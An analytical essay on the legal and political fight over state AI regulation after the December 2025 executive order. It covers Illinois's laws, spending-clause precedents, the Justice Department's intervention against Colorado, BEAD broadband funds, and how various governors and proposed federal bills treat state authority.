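In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found that Congress had exceeded its powers by threatening to withhold all existing Medicaid funding from states that refused to expand the programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. That funding made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget.

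Illinois would have a weak compulsion claim. It has roughly $200 million in one-time non-deployment funds at stake, compared with an annual general-funds budget of about $55 billion, so its position is much closer to South Dakota's than to that of the Medicaid states. Arguments about clear notice and relatedness are more promising. The federal government allocated the BEAD money to states in 2023, but added the AI condition more than two years later, and the condition depends on the undefined word "onerous". Laws about AI in hiring or therapy also have very little to do with extending fibre to rural homes.

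But *Dole* and *NFIB* both concern conditions that Congress wrote, and here the president wrote the condition. *City of Chicago v. Sessions* (2018), from the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, is a closer match. The Justice Department had required cities seeking certain police grants to give immigration agents access to jails and notice of prisoners' release dates. The court ruled against the department because Congress had not given it the power to impose those conditions. Congress had set the formula for distributing Chicago's grant money, and it did the same for most BEAD money, which it divided largely by how many places lacked broadband.

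The administration would presumably reply that the BEAD statute lets the Commerce official in charge approve additional uses of the money. The official does have that discretion, but letting a state spend its share on laptops is different from denying it that share because of a hiring law. The word "guaranteed" is still slightly too strong, since states also need federal approval of their plans.

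The order is worded to meet some of these objections. States with onerous laws lose non-deployment funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so if federal law allows no exclusion, the clause requires none. A judge might well refuse to rule until Commerce had issued a notice and applied it to someone. Such wording does not always save an order, though. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against Trump's order on "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration agents, even though that order required officials to act consistently with the law. The court found that the rest of the text plainly directed them to withhold money without authorization from Congress.

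Conditions on discretionary grants are easier for the administration to defend. Congress often lets an agency set criteria and choose among applicants, and no state is entitled to win a competition. An agency running an AI research programme might have a decent case for considering a state's AI laws, but one paying for bridge repairs would struggle to explain the connection. Either agency would need authority in the statute that created the grant. The order tells agencies to work out whether they may add the condition, and that instruction does not seem unlawful. Any illegality would come when an agency imposed a condition it had no power to impose.

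### What the Task Force did

Under the January memo, the Attorney General or a designee chairs the Task Force, with members from several senior offices and the Civil Division. Its first known opportunity to act came on 9 April 2026, when the private company xAI sued Colorado over the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, which was due to take effect on 30 June. xAI claimed the law violated free speech, due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, the first time it had intervened in a case against state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. The department did not tell Axios whether the intervention was part of the Task Force's work.

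The department relied only on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race, sex and similar characteristics. It did not use interstate commerce or preemption, which Trump's order had mentioned first, so its first intervention did not test the order's main legal theories. The department had a procedural reason to choose equal protection, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join equal protection cases of general public importance.

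Its complaint had two counts, as Barnes & Thornburg explain. The first was that Colorado made companies liable for unequal results even when nobody intended them, and that a company could protect itself only by taking race and sex into account when it built a model. In hiring, where one applicant's gain is another's loss, that would mean discriminating against somebody. The second count challenged an exemption for AI used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The complaint, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer (2026), remarked "whatever that means" about increasing diversity.

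House Bill 3773 has no such exemption, so the second count would not work against Illinois. The first might, because the Illinois law also covers discriminatory effects without requiring intent. But federal employment law has restricted practices with unequal effects since a Supreme Court decision in 1971, and Congress wrote the rule into statute in 1991. A court that fully accepted the department's theory would put that statute in doubt too.

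No court is known to have ruled on either count. On the day of the intervention, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. The Washington Legal Foundation wrote that three days later the court "fully blocked" enforcement, and counted the case as the Task Force's first win. But on 1 May, Barnes & Thornburg expected the law to take effect on 30 June unless a court stopped it. Neither account describes a finding that the law was unconstitutional.

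Colorado then replaced the law with a weaker one that requires companies to tell people when AI influences important decisions about them, in areas such as jobs, housing and banking. Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, attributed the retreat partly to pressure from Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, and the Justice Department may not have been the main cause. The department got much of what it wanted, but it did not get a precedent to use against Illinois. The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that the department had depended on xAI to sue and would have more difficulty in cases it brought alone.

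In August the department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make nude images of people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without becoming a party. According to *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), from the left-leaning news site Raw Story, the department cited Trump's order and objected that Minnesota defines intimate body parts more broadly than federal law does. Its example was an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which Minnesota's law would cover and federal law would not.

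That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but a state can usually forbid more than federal law does unless Congress intended otherwise. The filing also makes Illinois's laws on sexual images look slightly more vulnerable to legal challenge than they did in December 2025. However, xAI was objecting to a restriction on the technology, and Illinois mainly punishes people who share such images.

The other agencies did less. The Commerce Department is not known to have published its overdue list of onerous laws, so the FCC's deadline has apparently not started to run. The FTC said in April that its policy statement would come out "very soon", but had not issued it by late June, the Washington Legal Foundation reported. In July the administration issued a proposal against state AI laws. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal specifically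 mentioned Colorado's law, which Colorado had already repealed.

The Justice Department created another AI task force with a different job in November 2026. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

The threat of lawsuits did not stop states from legislating. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, told Levy that lawmakers had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. But pressure without a lawsuit or a list did work in Utah, where a bill stalled after the White House sent lawmakers a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed".

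### Illinois's broadband money

Illinois's BEAD allocation is $1.04 billion. On 12 May 2026 Pritzker wrote to ask Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to approve the state's plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pritzker Urges Secretary Lutnick to Release Illinois' BEAD Funding* (2026). Only Illinois and California were still waiting for approval. Capitol Wolf mentioned speculation that the administration was punishing two Democratic states or seeking leverage over them. That is possible, but there is no direct evidence that AI laws caused the delay, and many other states with AI laws had received approval.

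On 25 August, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, approved the Illinois plan, which provides $831 million to connect 142,546 locations. Fierce Network's *NTIA signs off on Illinois BEAD final proposal* (2026) put the remaining non-deployment funds at about $169 million, which matches an allocation rounded down to $1 billion. The $1.04 billion figure in Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois BEAD Plan Approved* would leave about $209 million. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that in early September the state still needed a further approval from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce agency.

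The order threatens only the remainder, which nobody has been able to spend yet. In March NTIA postponed its guidance on how states could use the $21 billion left over nationally and which states might be ineligible, as Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported. On 3 September NTIA announced that some of the money would go to another round of network building. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the round would cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). Guidance on other uses would follow once NTIA had a clearer estimate of that cost. The round could run until June 2027 if every step takes the maximum time.

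This reduces the amount of money the AI condition can affect, because money that Illinois spends on new connections is not part of the non-deployment funds. A state with no AI law is waiting for the same guidance. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of senators, led by Democrat Jeanne Shaheen and Republican Susan Collins, was still asking for it at the end of September. In June, Levy found no sign that the White House had withheld money from a state over an AI law, and there is no known case since.

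California's dispute over BEAD in autumn 2026 concerned broadband laws, not AI laws. The state had until 1 November to accept a $1.42 billion grant. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) explains that acceptance would stop California from enforcing certain broadband laws for 14 years, including its rules on affordable service and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The restriction, called Condition 50, applies to state regulation of internet providers that receive BEAD money. NTIA wrote it before Trump signed the order, and it does not mention AI laws as a reason to refuse funds. It is also easier to defend as related to the grant, because it concerns broadband. Illinois may face the same condition, since NTIA put it in the programme's general terms, but that would not be a penalty for House Bill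 3773 or the AI Safety Measures Act.

There is no known lawsuit between Illinois and the federal government over the order as of December 2026. Illinois would have had trouble bringing one because federal courts require an actual or imminent injury, and the state could not point to a law listed by Commerce, a notice of ineligibility or a withheld grant. If Commerce publishes its list and excludes Illinois from the remaining money, the state will have a much better case, and *City of Chicago v. Sessions* would be a good first precedent to cite.

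## Who should regulate AI: Pritzker, Newsom, DeSantis and other governors

In December 2025, Pritzker's office objected to a president overriding state AI laws but did not say whether Pritzker would accept Congress doing so. He mostly answered that question between July and November 2026, largely in his own words rather than through his office.

When he signed the AI Safety Measures Act on 6 July, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". He blamed their inaction on politicians "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", as Dougherty reported. There is some evidence for the charge. KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among companies that had spent tens of millions of dollars to block or weaken action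 in Congress. But the industry was divided, since OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill Pritzker signed, and its spending did not always succeed, as the Senate's 99–1 vote had shown.

### Pritzker's requests to Washington

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could end civilisation within a decade. According to *Pritzker asks feds to regulate AI amid growing concern; Trump not convinced* (Reed, 2026), Pritzker responded by asking the federal government to hold congressional hearings on AI safety, create a coordinated federal plan for developing the technology safely, and bar AI and "big tech" companies from lobbying against regulation. Trump was unmoved, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that negative voices were "bringing up things that won't happen".

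The lobbying request is hard to defend. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and a ban on lobbying by only one side of a debate would be especially likely to fail in court. Under the rule as Reed described it, OpenAI could have kept lobbying for the Illinois bill, while a technology company that disliked the audits could not have lobbied against it.

Pritzker went further in a television interview on 20 September, reported in ABC News' *Gov. Pritzker* (2026). "You can't do this state by state," he said, calling for a national effort and an international one with American allies. He described AI as "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons" but did not want to shut it down. He also declined to back Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because he thought a ban could not work now that AI already exists.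 That reason doesn't quite answer Sanders's proposal, which is about systems more powerful than the existing ones.

Pritzker and Trump both saw problems with regulating AI state by state, but for opposite reasons. Trump, who had complained that developers could not go to fifty states for approval, thought the states were doing too much. When Pritzker said "You can't do this state by state", his concern was that even an active state could not do enough. He told ABC that the administration was content to let the industry's leaders "self-govern and self-regulate".

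Two days after the interview, Pritzker signed an executive order creating the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Cabinet, an unpaid advisory group of outside experts and officials from about eight state agencies. It will work on policy proposals through 2027, according to *Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation* (Carson, 2026). The governor's press release, which Miller (2026) reproduced in *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards*, gave "the lack of federal action" as a reason for the order. The cabinet is to prepare the state for AI-related incidents and protect public assets such as water systems.

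The cabinet will also study new forms of regulation. Illinois might require data centres to meet safety standards to receive tax incentives or permits, or include such standards in its purchasing contracts. It might also adopt strict liability, under which a company pays for harm its AI causes even if it took reasonable care. The cabinet can only recommend these measures, but the decision to study them suggests that Pritzker neither expects nor wants Congress to take AI regulation away from the states.

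Some of these ideas would also fit the carve-out in the order's plans for federal legislation. The carve-out clearly covers purchasing standards and probably covers data-centre tax incentives, but not strict liability for AI companies in general.

### A federal minimum or a federal replacement?

A federal law can set a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more than Congress does. Either would create a national standard, but only a ceiling would give companies the single rulebook that Trump promised.

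Pritzker came closest to choosing between them in November, when he published about 200 proposals for the newly elected Congress the day after the midterm elections. His announcement, the State of Illinois Newsroom's *Gov. Pritzker Releases "Fighting for Illinois"* (2026), includes "implement AI guardrails" among the calls he was renewing, alongside a higher minimum wage and universal healthcare. WTTW News' *With New Democratic Congress Incoming, Pritzker Calls for Federal AI Regulations* (2026) lists the plan's three technology proposals: durable federal privacy laws, energy and water efficiency rules for data centres, and federal requirements for AI risk assessment, testing and monitoring.

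According to WTTW News, Pritzker also wanted federal action to build on state leadership and not override what Illinois and other states had already done. This is a reporter's paraphrase, but it clearly suggests a federal floor that states could exceed. The wording protects existing laws but leaves some doubt about future ones. Congress could arguably respect it by keeping the AI Safety Measures Act while barring Illinois from adding strict liability in 2028.

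Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul was more explicit. In September he joined a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general in asking Congress for immediate AI legislation that "maintains states' ability to oversee the industry" (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). Raoul is elected separately and does not speak for the governor, but the act Pritzker signed in July also accepts a federal standard only if it is about as strict. Pritzker probably wants a federal minimum and would mind losing an Illinois rule much less if Congress had adopted the same one.

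That position is consistent with his office's December 2025 statement, which called the order "a blatant federal overreach" but did not commit him to the view that AI regulation should be left to the states. He therefore has a constitutional objection to presidents overriding state laws without Congress, and a separate, non-constitutional objection to Congress replacing those laws with something weaker.

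### Three states and a national standard

Supporters of the Illinois act responded to the complaint about fifty different sets of state rules by arguing that the large states could pass nearly identical laws. California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's population, but lawmakers estimated that they make up about 40% of the US AI market, Dougherty reported. The sponsors argued that this was enough to create a de facto national standard. In September, Pritzker's office also claimed that Illinois, California and other states had already effectively set the national standards, according to *Pritzker asks feds to regulate AI amid growing concern; Trump not convinced* (Stapleton, 2026).

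The 40% figure comes from the lawmakers themselves, and it is unclear whether "market" means sales, users or companies. The argument does not really depend on the figure, because a developer normally releases one model for the whole country, and no developer will stop serving a fifth of Americans to avoid publishing a safety framework. People in Ohio can read a framework written for California too. Similarly, an auditor who checks whether a company follows its safety procedures in Illinois has checked them for everyone who uses the model.

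The three laws also have a lot in common. Davis Wright Tremaine found that Illinois's law closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concluded that the three states had "effectively created a national compliance standard", because federal legislation was unlikely in the near term. The law firm Skadden instead said that Illinois had added to "an emerging patchwork".

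Both descriptions are fair, because a company can meet three similar laws by following the strictest version of each rule. For example, New York requires one independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply, while Illinois requires one every year, so a developer that complies with the Illinois rule does more than New York requires. This approach fails if one state requires what another forbids, or if the states require the same information in different forms and on different dates.

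OpenAI's support depended on states keeping their laws aligned. The large developers had pushed for a federal framework, and in April testimony Caitlin Niedermeyer described aligned state laws as a route to "a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI endorsed Illinois as one of several states taking a similar approach. This did not amount to support for state regulation in general, and the company cannot be expected to back the next Illinois bill if it diverges from other states' laws.

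The claim also applies only to frontier models. Illinois's rules on therapy and hiring don't follow a common template, so the sponsors' answer doesn't help a company selling a therapy chatbot in twenty states. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told Capitol News Illinois that she worried about conflicting state laws on frontier models, chatbots, and uses such as education and therapy. Even Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the act in the House, said he would prefer robust federal regulation of catastrophic risk to a patchwork of fifty laws.

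If three states set the rules for everyone, people in the other 47 live under AI rules written by legislators they cannot vote out. The White House made this complaint in December, and Pritzker's office nearly conceded the factual part of it by boasting of a national standard. One reply is that other states benefit from public safety reports at no cost, and that Congress can replace the arrangement at any time. That is a good defence of disclosure rules, but it would be less convincing if Texas and Florida used their own large markets to make developers change how their models answer political questions. Anyone who thinks market size entitles Illinois to set a national standard has to explain why it wouldn't also entitle Texas and Florida to set one.

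### Newsom's charge of corruption

California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, attacked the order on the day Trump signed it. "President Trump and Davis Sacks aren't making policy — they're running a con," he said, misnaming David Sacks. *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, from Newsom's office, accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates. Pritzker's spokesperson had made a milder criticism, saying the move protected only the wealthy.

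Newsom's office did not identify a payment or an investment that the order would benefit. Sacks's ties to a venture capital firm are a legitimate reason to ask about conflicts of interest, but a conflict would not prove a con, and it would have little bearing on whether the order is lawful or whether fifty sets of rules are bad for start-ups.

Newsom's office made a better argument about innovation in the same statement. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, it said, the San Francisco Bay Area received 51% of the AI start-up funding recorded on Carta, a platform that companies use to track their shares. It also counted 33 of the world's top 50 privately held AI companies in California. Stanford researchers cited by KQED found that California had passed 42 AI laws in a decade, more than any other state. That so many AI companies are in California despite these laws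 suggests that state regulation has not driven them away.

The funding figures are good evidence against the claim that state AI laws had already crippled the industry when Trump signed the order. They do not show that the newer laws are harmless, because they end in mid-2025, before California enacted its frontier-model law that September. The Bay Area was also the centre of the technology industry long before California regulated AI.

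Newsom's office also listed the California laws it thought the order threatened, including child-safety protocols, protections for performers and safeguards against catastrophic harm. Pritzker's statement was less specific. The two states were equally cautious about going to court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued the Trump administration 49 times that year, but he told reporters that "we don't sue until there's action that we can take".

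### DeSantis, Hochul and the governors in between

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made the narrowest legal argument. On 8 December 2025, after Trump promised an order creating "One Rulebook", DeSantis wrote on X that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", though Congress theoretically could. He was correct, and he stated the point behind Pritzker's use of "unlawful" more precisely. The order Trump signed three days later is compatible with DeSantis's argument because it repeals no state law.

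DeSantis conceded that Congress had the power to block state AI laws, but he opposed earlier proposals to do so without setting federal rules in their place, calling them an amnesty for AI companies. He also had his own plans to protect, having proposed an AI "bill of rights" for Florida that month. The state Senate passed a version in 2026, but the House, which his party also controlled, did not take it up in the regular session.

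Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a Republican, had opposed preemption even when it came from Congress. In June 2025 she led a group of 17 Republican governors who asked congressional leaders to drop the pause on state AI laws from the budget bill. Utah Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, was willing to leave companies fairly free to develop powerful models, but wanted states to be able to act when a company sold harmful chatbots to children. Cox's approach would protect Illinois's therapy law better than its AI Safety Measures Act, which regulates the developers of the most powerful models.

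New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, acted most like Pritzker. She signed her state's frontier-model law in December 2025, about a week after Trump signed the order. She said it built on California's law to create a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. Pritzker made much the same case when he signed the Illinois act seven months later.

Jared Polis of Colorado was the clearest exception among Democratic governors. When he signed Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, he wrote that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation, and that the federal government should regulate the issue and preempt the states. His view makes it harder to describe the dispute as Democrats defending state laws against a Republican president. He is also a more neutral source of support for the administration's policy argument than Sacks, since he was criticising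 a bill from his own party that he was about to sign. But Polis wanted federal rules to replace the state ones, while Trump's order threatened the state laws first and left the federal rules for later.

### What the federal proposals would do to state laws

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress the legislative plan that the order had called for. Trump asked lawmakers for a uniform AI standard to replace state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Heads for Uphill Battle in Uncertain Congress* (2026). The plan would also reduce regulation, speed up data-centre construction and set online safeguards for children. It would not satisfy Pritzker or Newsom, but it fully meets DeSantis's constitutional objection because Congress would preempt the state laws. It comes closest to what Polis asked for, although he wanted federal consumer protection as well as fewer rules.

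Members of Congress then tried to trade preemption for real federal duties. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Illinois's audit duties start in January 2028, so a three-year freeze that began in late 2026 and covered frontier models would still have been in force when the first audits were due.

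Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as setting uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and catastrophic-risk assessment, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Those are also the main subjects of the Illinois act. Pritzker could have said that Congress was finally passing "similar legislation", but he would then have had to decide how much he objected to it replacing the Illinois act.

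By December he may not have had to choose. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three serious frontier AI bills in Congress: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors include one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

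All three therefore fit Pritzker's November position. The MONITOR Act goes furthest towards the testing he asked for, because developers would need federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Newsom and Hochul could keep their frontier laws under any of the three. Newsom might be less happy about putting the regulator in the Commerce Department, which Trump's order told to list onerous state laws, but keeping California's law would give him some protection if the federal regulator did little. DeSantis could not object to any of them on constitutional grounds. Polis would have more reason to be disappointed, because companies would face a new federal regime as well as the stricter state ones.

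The administration had moved closer to some of what Pritzker wanted, without accepting state regulation. In September it signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies that asks them to use independent external auditors, and in December it gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire them. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Companies can withdraw from the accord, however, whereas Illinois can fine a large developer that skips its audit.

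Democrats will lead the new Congress from January 2027, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. WTTW News thought it uncertain whether he would want to sign one. To sign a bill that leaves stronger state laws in place, he would also have to give up the single rulebook he promised in December 2025.
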